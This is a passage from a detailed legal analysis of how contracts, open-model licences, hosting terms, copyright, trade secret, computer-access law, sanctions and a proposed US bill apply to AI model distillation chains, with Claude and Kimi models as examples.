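A developer also can't avoid A's terms by having someone else click "accept" on its behalf. If an employee or contractor opens the account as the developer's agent, the developer is the customer. The "No Agency" clause in OpenAI's agreement covers only the relationship between OpenAI and its customer, so it doesn't prevent the customer from being someone else's agent. A company that buys B's developer may take on that developer's existing liabilities, depending on how it structures the purchase.

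Developers who train on both A and B need permission for each. B's licence doesn't permit the use of A's outputs, and OpenAI's ban has no exception for small amounts. Proving a breach would probably require training records, since an attribution test may not distinguish A from B.

C's developer could break Anthropic's commercial terms without distilling anything. On a literal reading, a rival laboratory that had Claude write its training code would have accessed Claude to build a competing product. Anyone checking C should therefore ask what its developer used Claude for, as well as whether the training data contains Claude's text.

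### What B's developer can and can't permit

A licensor can grant only the rights it has, so Moonshot's licence for K2.5 can't waive any claim that belongs to Anthropic. A claim for breach of contract would be against Moonshot, so C's developer would need Anthropic's permission only if Anthropic had rights that hold against everyone. That depends on whether the outputs or the weights are anyone's property.

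OpenAI assigns any rights it has in the outputs to the customer, without making the assignment depend on compliance with its terms. Anthropic assigns any rights it has "Subject to Customer's compliance with these Terms". A customer who distils Claude in breach of those terms may therefore never receive those rights, and couldn't then pass them on with a dataset or a model.

Legal Layer goes further and argues that anyone who builds on a model trained in breach of another licence inherits the violation. This is too strong as a claim about contracts, because only the party who made the promise has breached it. The argument is better when C contains B's weights, because C's developer then needs a valid licence for them. Legal Layer also relies on trade secret law, which has separate rules for people who know or should know that material was wrongly obtained.

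C's developer usually has no recourse against B's developer if someone does bring a claim. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* licence, like the standard MIT licence, offers the model "as is" and disclaims any warranty of noninfringement. Legal Layer suggests a clause in which the supplier warrants that it didn't use anyone's outputs in breach of their terms, and agrees to cover resulting claims. Someone buying C from a company might get this clause, but someone downloading B for free almost certainly won't. A warranty also helps little if the supplier can't pay or doesn't know what its own teacher models were trained on.

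### How open-model licences treat distillation

The name of a model family often isn't enough to identify the licence. These are the main designs, with the versions they cover:

| Licence | Examples | Effect on someone training another model on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5.2 | No restriction on outputs |
| Apache 2.0 | Inkling, Gemma 4, Qwen3.8-27B, gpt-oss-20b | No restriction on outputs |
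| Modified MIT | Kimi K2, K2.5, K2.6 | No express restriction, but very large products must display the Kimi name |
| Kimi K3 licence | Kimi K3 | Some companies need a separate agreement before any commercial use |
| Llama licence | Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 | Allowed, but a published model's name must begin with "Llama" |
| Older Gemma terms | Gemma 1 to 3n | A model trained to imitate Gemma is a derivative |
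| DeepSeek's older licence, based on OpenRAIL | DeepSeek-Coder, original DeepSeek-V3 | A model trained to imitate the original is a derivative |

The MIT licence doesn't mention distillation, but DeepSeek explicitly allowed it when it released R1, telling developers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" DeepSeek (2025) also lists "training other models (such as model distillation)" among the allowed uses of its paid service. Apache 2.0 has more detailed rules about patents and notices, but it doesn't restrict outputs either. OpenAI uses Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss-20b, so a developer may train a rival on that model's answers, though not on answers from ChatGPT.

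**DeepSeek's older licence** also allowed distillation, as DeepSeek's FAQ confirms, but it counted some students as derivatives. The definition, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, covers a model made from the original's weights or output "in order to cause the other model to perform similarly to the Model". A developer who trains on V3's worked solutions probably has that aim, while one who uses V3 to remove spam from web pages does not. The developer of a derivative has to pass the original's use restrictions on to anyone who receives the new model.

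Google's older Gemma terms use nearly the same definition, which expressly includes training on synthetic data from Gemma. Legal Layer argues that if a developer publishes Gemma's answers under a Creative Commons licence, anyone who later trains an imitation of Gemma on that dataset is immediately subject to Google's terms. But that person accepted the dataset's licence, not Google's, and a definition in a contract can't bind someone who never agreed to the contract. The definition does affect developers who accepted the terms by using Gemma itself. Gemma 4 avoids the problem because it uses the Apache 2.0 licence, although some specialised Gemma models remain under the older terms.

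**Meta's Llama licences** for Llama 2 and 3 didn't allow training other models on the outputs, but those from Llama 3.1 onwards do, with attribution, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) marks up the changes between those two versions. The 3.1 licence's naming requirement covers models trained on "any outputs or results of the Llama Materials", and the same words appear in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* and *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*. The requirement applies only if the developer distributes the new model or makes it available.

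Developers don't always follow the naming rule exactly. DeepSeek called one of its students DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which includes "Llama" but doesn't begin with it. People can still tell from the name that the student came from Llama, which most would otherwise have to learn from its documentation.

**Moonshot's K2 licence** has a less precise trigger. The published text requires a company to display the Kimi name if K2 or a derivative "is used for" a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. In a discussion among open-source licensing specialists, Duan (2025), in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, asked whether this would cover someone who used Kimi only to clean training data for another model.

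The same question arises for Inkling, whose early training data came partly from K2.5. If generating that data means that K2.5 "is used for" Inkling, a large enough product based on Inkling should display the Kimi name. The Apache Software Foundation interprets the condition more narrowly, as covering the deployment of Kimi but not the use of code Kimi wrote. The narrower interpretation seems more natural for training data too, but the licence's wording is ambiguous.

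The K3 licence is a bigger change. A company that gives others access to language models or fine-tuning as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 "for any commercial purpose" if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. The threshold covers the group's whole revenue, and the service doesn't have to include K3. On a literal reading, a laboratory over the threshold that sells access only to its own models would need Moonshot's agreement before training its next model on K3's answers.

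The exception for internal use probably wouldn't help such a laboratory. It excludes any use that makes K3's outputs or "underlying capabilities" available to others, and selling a model trained on K3 arguably does that. Another exception covers use through Moonshot's own products or certified partners, but then the developer has to check the terms of those services. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. Willison notes that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and not "open source".

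Other recent models besides K3 have revenue thresholds. Alibaba requires a separate licence for its largest Qwen3.8 model if a company sells model access or a coding assistant and its revenue passes $50 million over 12 months. Mistral grants no rights to Devstral 2 if a company's monthly revenue exceeds $20 million. Smaller models in both families are licensed under Apache 2.0. A developer who relied on the licence of an older or smaller model in the same family could easily be wrong about what is allowed, so the record for each teacher should include its exact version and a copy of the licence from the day of use.

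### Whether copyleft could reach a distilled model

A copyleft licence lets people use and change a work on condition that they publish any derivatives under the same licence. In *Distillation and OSS Licensing*, contributors to the Open Source Initiative's forum discuss a draft licence that would extend this condition to models trained on another model's outputs to imitate it.

The dispute is partly about whether such a licence would still count as open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition forbids a licence from restricting other software. One contributor compares the draft clause to a graphics program that claims control over every image people make with it, which the open-source community wouldn't accept. Another replies that the clause is much narrower, because it would apply only to people who had downloaded the model and accepted the licence, and only if they distributed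 a model distilled from it.

The reply shows that the clause wouldn't control ordinary outputs, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A student model can have a different design and completely different weights from its teacher, so there is a good case that it is separate software. It is also unclear whether copyright law would treat the student as a derivative. The clause might still work as a contract, but the licensor would have to prove that the student was distilled from that particular teacher. The contributors mention OpenMDW, a permissive model licence that puts no conditions on outputs.

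Copyleft terms could in principle pass along a chain of models. C's developer downloads B and publishes C under B's licence, and the next developer accepts the same terms with C. But someone who trains on a public dataset of B's answers, or uses B through a website, without ever seeing the licence has not agreed to its terms. Copyleft would therefore bind the developers who downloaded the weights but leave out many of the other people it was meant to cover.

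### Terms added by the host

Many developers don't run large open models themselves. Kimi K3's weights alone take up 1.56 terabytes, so renting access from a host is often cheaper than buying the hardware. The host's own contract can forbid distillation even if the model's licence allows it.

The data company Databricks does this with the Kimi models it hosts. Its customers may not use the models or their output to "build, train, distill, develop, or improve" anything that competes with them. If Thinking Machines had generated Inkling's starter data through a service with that clause, it could have broken a contract without using Claude. The K2.5 licence would not have excused the breach, because permission to use the weights is separate from the terms of a hosting service.

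NanoGPT, which resells access to models from many hosts, tracks these differences. Its *Distillation Policy* lists one representative open Qwen model as usable for distillation through 35 providers but not through the other 21 (37.5%), even though the weights and licence are the same.

The count of 35 depends on how NanoGPT interprets each contract. NanoGPT marks a route as allowed if the host's terms don't mention training on outputs and the model's licence allows it, so not all 35 are explicit permissions. NanoGPT also warns that terms change and that its labels aren't legal advice. A developer who plans to distil through a host should save the host's terms with the dataset, because the model's name and licence won't show later whether the collection was allowed.

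### Five users of the same chain

Suppose that Anthropic's allegation is correct, with Claude as A and Kimi K2.5 as B. The contracts would affect five users as follows:

| User | Anthropic's terms | K2.5's licence | Other terms or claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer using Claude's API | Apply. The customer may not build a competing model or support someone else's attempt. | Doesn't apply | The terms of any reseller or cloud platform |
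| Someone who uploads a dataset of their own Claude answers | Apply to the uploader but not to strangers who download the dataset. Uploading is riskier if it is meant to help a rival train. | Doesn't apply | The dataset's licence applies to people who download it |
| K2.5's developer | Apply if the developer or its agents opened the accounts | The developer grants it | Possible liability for inducing a breach if a reseller collected the answers |
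| Someone running K2.5 on their own computers | Don't apply through K2.5 alone | Applies, including the display rule for very large products | The licences of any other models or datasets used |
| Someone calling K2.5 through a host | Don't apply through K2.5 alone | Mainly concerns the host, but the display rule may matter for a large product | The host's terms, including any ban on distillation |

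One company can be in several rows. Thinking Machines, for example, has used both K2.5 and Claude. If it had collected some of K2.5's answers on its own machines and the rest through a host, it would need to check the host's terms only for the second batch.

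## What copyright, trade secret and computer-access law can reach

Property rights, unlike contracts, can be enforced against people who never agreed to them. A novelist, for example, can sue a stranger who copies the novel from a pirate website. If A's owner had such a right in A's answers, it could in principle enforce that right against B's developer, C's developer and everyone who uses C. But it would have to prove its case against each of them, and a claim that succeeds against the laboratory that extracted the answers may fail against a company that only downloaded B.

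### Copyright in a model's answers

American copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with an AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal on 18 March 2025 (Stanford Fair Use, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up the question in a later case.

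Thaler had waived the alternative argument that the author was the person who built the machine, according to Bloomberg Government's *Denial of Copyright to AI ‘Author’ Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). The court therefore didn't decide whether someone who both makes and uses an AI system can be the author of its output, as Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* explains. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the ruling will probably have little practical effect, because people can name themselves as authors. The question the court left open is less useful to the owner of a closed model such as Claude, because Anthropic makes the model and the customer uses it.

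The customer's claim is weak too. In a January 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that writing prompts doesn't by itself give a person enough control over the output to be its author. Its earlier guidance compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist (Henderson and Lemley, 2024, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*). If a laboratory sends Claude 100,000 mathematics problems, probably nobody owns the solutions. If a court found a right in them, Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms assign any rights the companies hold to the customer, though Anthropic's assignment depends on the customer complying with its terms.

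Copyright would also protect only the wording of the answers, not the skill behind them. Suppose Claude solves a scheduling problem with a 40-line program. Saving that program in a dataset copies it. A student model that later solves a similar problem with its own program has learned a method, and copyright doesn't cover methods. C's developer copied B's programs and never had Claude's. C's output could infringe only if it was substantially similar to something Claude wrote. A third party would be more likely to win such a case. If Claude had memorised a page of a novel and the page had passed through B to C, the novelist could sue C's developer.

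A defendant could also argue fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Variant's *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by an investment firm that favours distillation as a check on the largest laboratories, discusses *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, which would help Anthropic. The court rejected the fair use defence of a start-up that had trained a rival legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' case summaries, but those summaries were written by people, not generated by a model. Anthropic has also relied on fair use to defend its own training on books, so any argument it made for narrowing the defence would help the authors who sue it.

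### Copyright in the weights

Whether copyright protects model weights is unsettled. Henderson and Lemley think it usually doesn't, because an automated process, not a person, chooses the billions of numbers, and because the numbers function as a procedure. The best counterexample is object code, the binary form of a computer program, which copyright protects even though people can't normally read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is translated from a program someone wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.

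In second-hand distillation, whether copyright protects model weights matters more to B's developer than to A's owner, because a distiller never sees A's weights. If C's developer fine-tunes Kimi K2.5, it copies K2.5's weights, and any copyright in them would most plausibly belong to Moonshot. An open licence normally works by permitting what copyright would otherwise forbid. Without copyright, Moonshot would have to enforce its display rule as a contract, which is harder against someone who got the weights from a re-uploaded copy with the licence missing.

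The Digital Millennium Copyright Act has the same weakness, because it forbids breaking technical locks only when they protect copyrighted works. In 2024 the Copyright Office took the view that getting around a model's guardrails isn't circumvention under that law.

Patents can bind people who have no contract with the owner and have copied nothing, but they are poorly suited to distillation. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins, 2026) notes that a patent owner would probably have to show that the student model's internal design falls within the patent, not just that the model behaves similarly.

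### Britain, the EU and China

British law has an unusual rule for text that a computer generates without a human author. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, such a work can have copyright for 50 years, and its author is whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation. That could be the customer who wrote the prompt or the company that built the model. If it is the company, Anthropic might still own answers that a customer collected in breach of its terms, because the assignment to the customer wouldn't have taken effect.

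This is the best copyright argument A's owner has, but it has several weak points. It's unclear how text with no human author can meet the separate requirement of originality. In December 2024 the government opened a consultation whose options included abolishing the rule, so anyone relying on it would need to check that it still applies. The copying would also have to take place in the United Kingdom. Even then, C's developer would have copied B's words, not Claude's.

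The EU has a separate database right, which protects investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data. Legal Layer suggests this right could cover extraction from a model. But the EU's highest court held in 2004 that money spent creating the data doesn't count, and Claude creates each answer anew. American companies also generally don't qualify for the right.

Chinese courts have been more willing to recognise copyright in AI output, but they have given it to users. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court protected an image made with the Stable Diffusion model because of the user's choices of prompts and settings. Other Chinese courts have refused protection where the user couldn't show enough creative input. On this reasoning, a distiller who wrote elaborate prompts would have a better claim to the answers than the model's owner.

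In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld an unfair-competition ruling for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, against a company whose model for turning people into cartoons had almost the same structure and parameters as Douyin's. That precedent could help the owner of weights that a rival copied. It is much less useful against the developer of a student model that has different weights and learned only from another model's answers.

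### What a trade secret claim requires

Trade secret law looks more promising for A's owner, because it needs no human author and can reach people who received the secret from someone else. The federal law is the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Under the definitions in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), a claim against C's developer would in outline have to establish that:

1. A's owner took reasonable measures to keep certain information secret.
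2. The information is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.
3. C's developer acquired, disclosed or used that information without consent.
4. C's developer knew, or had reason to know, that the information came through someone who had used improper means or broken a duty to protect it.

Improper means include theft, bribery and misrepresentation. They don't include reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it.

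A trade secret claim must identify a secret, which is difficult here because Claude's ordinary answers are available to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj thinks this makes a claim over them very unlikely to succeed, and Jenkins is similarly doubtful under British and EU law. Using a fake account is misrepresentation, but it doesn't make the answers secret. The crime of economic espionage has the same limit. Under the United States Code, it covers people who use "fraud, artifice, or deception" to benefit a foreign government, but only if what they obtain is a trade secret.

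Hidden reasoning traces are a stronger basis for a trade secret claim than ordinary answers, because owners deliberately withhold them and competitors would find them valuable. Sokhansanj accepts that the case would change if distillers obtained full hidden traces or token probabilities, but sees no evidence that they have. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning traces, though the accusation alone doesn't establish what DeepSeek obtained. Anthropic described a method in which Claude wrote out reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. That text is a poor basis for a claim because it was itself an ordinary answer.

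Legal Layer proposes a broader theory, in which the trade secret is the model's learned behaviour, as encoded in its weights, and its answers are only the means by which a distiller extracts that behaviour. Variant points out that no court has accepted this theory.

Legal Layer argues that someone who knowingly breaks a ban on distillation in the terms of service loses the protection for reverse engineering. The statute gives this some support. Its definition of misappropriation includes using a secret acquired under a duty to "limit the use" of it, and a training ban could arguably create that duty, provided there was a secret to begin with. But its definition of improper means mentions only a duty to keep information secret, which Anthropic's ban on training rival models doesn't impose.

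### *Compulife v. Newman*

The closest precedent concerns life insurance. Compulife made software that produced quotes from a secret database of insurance rates, and offered free quotes online. In the second of two appeal opinions, Judge Brasher (2024) sets out Compulife's accusation that its competitors copied its code and took part of its database. The competitors had a hacker's bot collect more than 43 million quotes in four days, or about 124 a second, according to vLex's *Man vs. Machine*. Anyone could have requested each quote, but a person would have needed thousands of hours to collect that many.

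A magistrate judge found no misappropriation. The appeals court reversed that ruling in 2020, and in 2024 it upheld a later finding that the competitors were liable. Applied to distillation, the case gives each side something:

| Issue | For A's owner | For the distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Public access to each item | Compulife's database stayed secret although every quote was public | The database existed before the bot arrived, whereas Claude writes its answers on request |
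| Scale | Collecting far more than a person could was improper | Anthropic sells automated access, so millions of requests aren't improper in themselves |
| Deception | Opening thousands of fake accounts is misrepresentation | The fake accounts got the same kind of answers as honest ones |
| Reverse engineering | The protection is for people who hold a product free of restrictions | Inferring how a system works from its behaviour is what reverse engineering means |
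| Copied code | The scraping was itself a wrong, apart from the code | Compulife's competitors allegedly copied code as well, and distillers never see Claude's |

For ordinary answers, the distiller has the stronger argument. The court was cautious, and Proskauer, a law firm, notes that it acknowledged scraping can be legitimate. Legal Layer wants to extend the case to distillation but concedes that this would be untested. A claim over hidden traces would depend much less on *Compulife*, because the owner wouldn't have given those traces to anyone.

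The 2024 ruling also allowed each defendant to be held liable for the full damages despite their different levels of blame, according to the National Law Review's *Insuring Innovation* (2024). A company that funded an extraction could therefore owe as much as the people who ran it. A stranger who later downloads B wasn't part of the scheme, so A's owner would need a separate case against that person.

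### After B's weights are public

If B contains a trade secret belonging to A's owner, B's developer commits a further wrong by publishing the weights, since that discloses the secret to everyone. But publication also gives C's developer its best defence, because once anyone can download B, competitors can readily find out what it contains, and the information no longer meets the definition of a trade secret. A's owner keeps trade secret protection only for what B didn't learn, such as A's weights and the details of its training.

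Posting a trade secret online doesn't always end its legal protection. In a 2004 case about a program for unlocking DVDs, a California appeals court accepted that protection might survive an obscure or brief posting. But the program had already spread widely, so the court refused to uphold an order against republishing it. The owner of a closed model would have to act very quickly after the release of a popular open one.

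A's owner would also have to prove what C's developer knew. A judge dismissed xAI's trade secret claims against OpenAI because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. If knowledge is hard to show when employees move directly between companies, it will be harder to show when a developer has only downloaded a public file.

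Public accusations make a claim of ignorance less believable, though. Anthropic had accused Moonshot five months before Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026. A week after the release, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Moonshot disputes that claim. OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

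Liability under the statute depends on what a person knew or had reason to know "at the time of disclosure or use". So a company that downloaded B in good faith could still be liable if it kept using B after A's owner sent detailed evidence. But C's developer must have reason to know that it received a *trade secret* through fake accounts, not just that Moonshot may have used them. The information must also have remained a trade secret after publication.

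### Computer access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it unlawful to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Some courts used to apply it to people who had merely broken a website's terms. The Supreme Court ended that in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that users exceed authorised access when they enter a part of the system that is off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose.

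For distillation, the result depends on how the extractor got in:

- A customer with a valid account who trains a rival model on the answers breaks the terms but probably not this law.
- Someone who uses another person's credentials to pass a login probably breaks it. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions for doing this on a public state website.
- Someone whom Anthropic has banned, and who returns through fake accounts, may well break it. Variant reports that courts have accepted this theory in scraping cases.

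A false name on a first account, before any ban, is less clear, because Anthropic did let that person in.

A private claimant must also show at least $5,000 of loss. If Anthropic spent $20,000 tracing fake accounts, some courts would count that money, but others require harm to the computer system. Distillation may cause none, since the extractor is using capacity that Anthropic sells. Nor can the claimant safely rely on the value of the answers to meet the threshold. Trespass to chattels, an older claim for interfering with property, fails in California for a similar reason. Henderson and Lemley explain that the state's supreme court requires damage to the computers themselves.

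C's developer can download B and train on it without accessing A's computers, so the Act doesn't apply, even if the developer knows exactly how Moonshot got its data. Removing B's refusals isn't hacking either, because B's developer has already given the public access to every part of the model. The position changes only if C's developer opens its own fake accounts with A, which would make it an extractor too.

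### When copyright law displaces a contract

Because the answers are not copyrighted, A's owner depends heavily on its terms of service. But federal copyright law can pre-empt, or override, state-law claims that serve the same function as copyright, including contract claims. This can happen even when the material is not copyrighted.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the owner of Twitter sued a company that collected and sold public posts. Judge William Alsup dismissed the claims over copying and selling them. He found that X was trying to exclude others from posts that its users owned and that it had only a non-exclusive licence to use. He also found that X's terms would have prevented fair use and taken material such as user names and likes out of the public domain. He said X was building its own "private copyright system" through standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

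Henderson and Lemley think this reasoning applies closely to bans on training rival models. OpenAI assigns users its rights in its models' answers but forbids them to use those answers to compete. An appeals court in New York ruled similarly in 2022, when it rejected a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius, which had accused Google of copying its transcriptions.

Other courts disagree. Most of them let a contract claim survive if it requires an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim, and many treat a promise as that element. Variant cites a survey of four decades of decisions in which courts usually enforced the contract. Judge Alsup distinguished standard terms from deals that sophisticated companies negotiate. A company that negotiated a large contract for Claude would therefore have a weaker pre-emption argument than someone who clicked "accept" on a free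 account. *Bright Data* is a trial court ruling, and the parties settled in June 2025 before any appeal.

When Reddit sued Anthropic for scraping, Anthropic argued that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. A federal judge disagreed in March 2026 and returned the case to state court, where Anthropic again argued that copyright law pre-empts Reddit's claims. Anthropic could still argue that its own terms are enforceable against a distiller, but the distiller would quote Anthropic's filings in response.

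Pre-emption can also protect people who never accepted the terms. Judge Alsup applied it to X's claim for interference with contracts, which is closely related to the claim A's owner might bring against a laboratory that paid a reseller to collect answers. Claims about deception are more likely to survive pre-emption. In Reddit's case, the judge let a claim for unjust enrichment stand because Reddit alleged bypassed safeguards and misrepresentation as well as copying.

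### Blocking imports

The US International Trade Commission can block imports over unfair trade practices, including some trade secret theft abroad. In 2011 an appeals court upheld its ban on railway wheels that a Chinese company had made using another firm's secret process. This power might seem suited to a foreign open-weight model.

The US International Trade Commission can't block downloads. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a company in Pakistan designed digital models of patients' teeth and sent the files to Texas, where an affiliate used them to make dental aligners. The Commission tried to stop the transmissions, but the appeals court held that it has power only over "articles", meaning physical things. A file of model weights isn't an article in this sense, though a robot shipped with C installed would be. Even then, A's owner would have to prove an unfair act connected with the robot,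 such as the use of a trade secret.

### Who can be sued

The table assumes American law, except where it mentions Britain.

| Right | Extractor | B's developer | C's developer | User of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in A's answers | Unlikely; arguable in Britain | Same, if it copied the answers | Only if it copies A's wording | Only if the user copies A's wording |
| Copyright in B's weights, if any exists | No claim unless it copies B | Probably the owner of the right | B's developer could sue if C breaks the licence | B's developer could sue if C contains its weights and the user breaks the licence |
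| Trade secret in ordinary answers | Weak claim | Weak claim | Very weak claim | Almost none |
| Trade secret in hidden traces | Good claim, if it obtained real traces by improper means | Good claim, if it knew or should have known | Weak once B is public | Almost none |
| Computer access | Good claim after a ban or with stolen credentials | Yes, if its staff did it or it joined the scheme | No, unless it did the same | No |
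| Import ban | Not for answers sent online | Not for downloaded weights | Possible for physical goods only | No direct claim |

B's developer may do the extraction itself or hire a reseller to do it. If it hires a reseller, what it knew and ordered matters.

### Proposals for a new right

Since existing law reaches C poorly, some people want a new right in model outputs. Guan proposes one in *Towards a Balanced Framework of AI Distillation*. A company that distils a commercial rival's model would pay a royalty based on usage for about one to three years, and nothing after that. No royalty would be due for academic research, trivial uses of a few answers, or student models that serve a different purpose. Developers would have to disclose their models' teachers, and distillation through hacking or other improper means would remain illegal.

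The case for such a right is that frontier models are very expensive to develop, and a company may invest less if rivals can cheaply copy the results. A short royalty would preserve some reward without giving anyone a permanent monopoly. But even a one-year royalty could outlast a model's time as its company's best. Moonshot, for example, released K3 about six months after K2.5.

Sokhansanj opposes new rights in model outputs, arguing that the leading laboratories learned from open-source software, published research and other people's writing, and that a right to stop others from learning from their models would concentrate power further. Sokhansanj would rather act against fake accounts and ban evasion. Henderson and Lemley also object to the double standard of laboratories learning from others' work while restricting what others learn from theirs, and would have legislation forbid specific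 harmful uses of AI. The Copyright Office's 2025 report likewise found no good case for additional protection of AI-generated material.

The double standard is a strong objection to an exclusive right, but a weaker one to Guan's plan, which would also set up collective payments to the writers and artists whose work trained the models. Second-hand distillation is a harder problem for that plan. If Inkling owed a royalty for what it learned from K2.5, someone would have to decide how much Anthropic should get. No available test can separate Claude's contribution from Moonshot's own work, and when fine-tuning and reinforcement learning depend on each other, even the total that Inkling gained from K2.5 has no single correct value.

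## When the intermediary is foreign

Moonshot is in Beijing, where American courts and agencies can't order its staff to do anything. But it relies on chips, customers and payments from other countries, and American law can interfere with all of these. The weights it has already published are a separate problem, because a copy of Kimi K2.5 runs without any further contact with Moonshot.

### Enforcing a judgment abroad

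An American court can hear a case against a Chinese laboratory. The federal trade secret law applies to conduct abroad if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), an appeals court let Motorola recover damages for the worldwide sales of Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, because Hytera had marketed the radios at American trade shows. Queries sent to American servers might also count as such an act, though A's owner would still have to prove that it had a trade secret.

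Collecting the money is harder. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American judgments on the basis of reciprocity, but they can refuse to enforce any that conflict with China's public interest. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, so A's owner couldn't rely on Chinese courts to help punish it.

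The owner could instead pursue money owed to the laboratory in the United States. Suppose a court awards Anthropic $10 million against Moonshot, and an American hosting company owes Moonshot $2 million. Anthropic could ask the court to redirect that $2 million to it, but would probably have to go to foreign courts for the rest. Someone who runs K2.5 on their own computers usually owes Moonshot nothing, so there is no payment to redirect.

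Courts can put more pressure on a company that sells a lot abroad than on a laboratory that gives its weights away, which has less to lose. When Hytera pursued a related lawsuit in Shenzhen, the American trial judge fined it $1 million a day and barred it from selling its radios anywhere until it dropped the suit. Hytera soon moved to do so.

### The Entity List

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, keeps a register of foreign organisations, the Entity List. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by American export rules needs a licence. The list doesn't restrict what comes from these organisations, so an American developer can download GLM-5.3 from Zhipu without a licence, but might need one to send Zhipu unpublished technical help.

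BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025, but Zhipu still released two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 later that year. The listing may have made these models slower or more expensive to train, but it's hard to tell how much, because separate controls already kept the best American chips from all Chinese companies.

According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the list, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

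### The White House memorandum and the House bill

The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 accused China-based actors of industrial-scale distillation but did not itself penalise anyone. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* lists the memorandum's commitments: the administration would share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

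*AI Distillation Attacks*, by the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes three gaps in the memorandum: it didn't connect distillation with chip exports, didn't consider Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries, and didn't name the legal powers the government would use.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 43–0 the day before to advance a bill with more specific penalties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), numbered H.R. 8283, would work as follows:

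1. Within 180 days, the government would assess which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and which had supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
2. It would report to Congress 30 days later and publish a list of the attackers.
3. A committee of officials would vote on adding certain attackers, and companies they mostly own, to the Entity List.
4. The President could also freeze the attackers' American property and bar Americans from dealing with them, which is called blocking.

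A model extraction attack means using queries to copy a closed model's capabilities into another model, where the queries bypass access controls, use false credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, coordination and timing of the queries. Anthropic's report relied on the same kinds of evidence, so the government could list a laboratory for collecting Claude's answers without proving that a released model had learned from them.

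The definition doesn't cover second-hand distillation. A company that trains only on K2.5's answers has not queried Claude, and the bill has no clause on later users of published weights. The attackers list could still make it harder for such a company to claim that it knew nothing about how Moonshot had trained K2.5.

As introduced, the bill also limits the required vote on the Entity List to attacks that happen after the government completes its assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would be due 30 days later and would cover only those 30 days. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February wouldn't require a vote. But the President's power to block also covers earlier attacks, and officials can already use the Entity List.

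The bill is not yet law. In June, more than 20 security experts and advocates asked Congress to put it into the annual defence act, according to FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026). In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still calling for Congress to pass it. If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

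### What blocking Moonshot would do to others

Blocking would affect companies differently depending on how much they deal with Moonshot:

| User | Likely effect of blocking Moonshot |
|---|---|
| An American host that pays Moonshot a share of its revenue | It would have to stop paying |
| A large American company that needs Moonshot's agreement to use Kimi K3 | It couldn't make the agreement without a US government licence |
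| An American developer with its own copy of K2.5 | Unclear, because it doesn't pay Moonshot or need to contact it |
| A European company with its own copy of K2.5 | Probably none, unless it pays Moonshot through an American bank |

Permissive licences therefore make sanctions less effective, and the stricter K3 licence makes them more effective, because large companies must deal with Moonshot directly.

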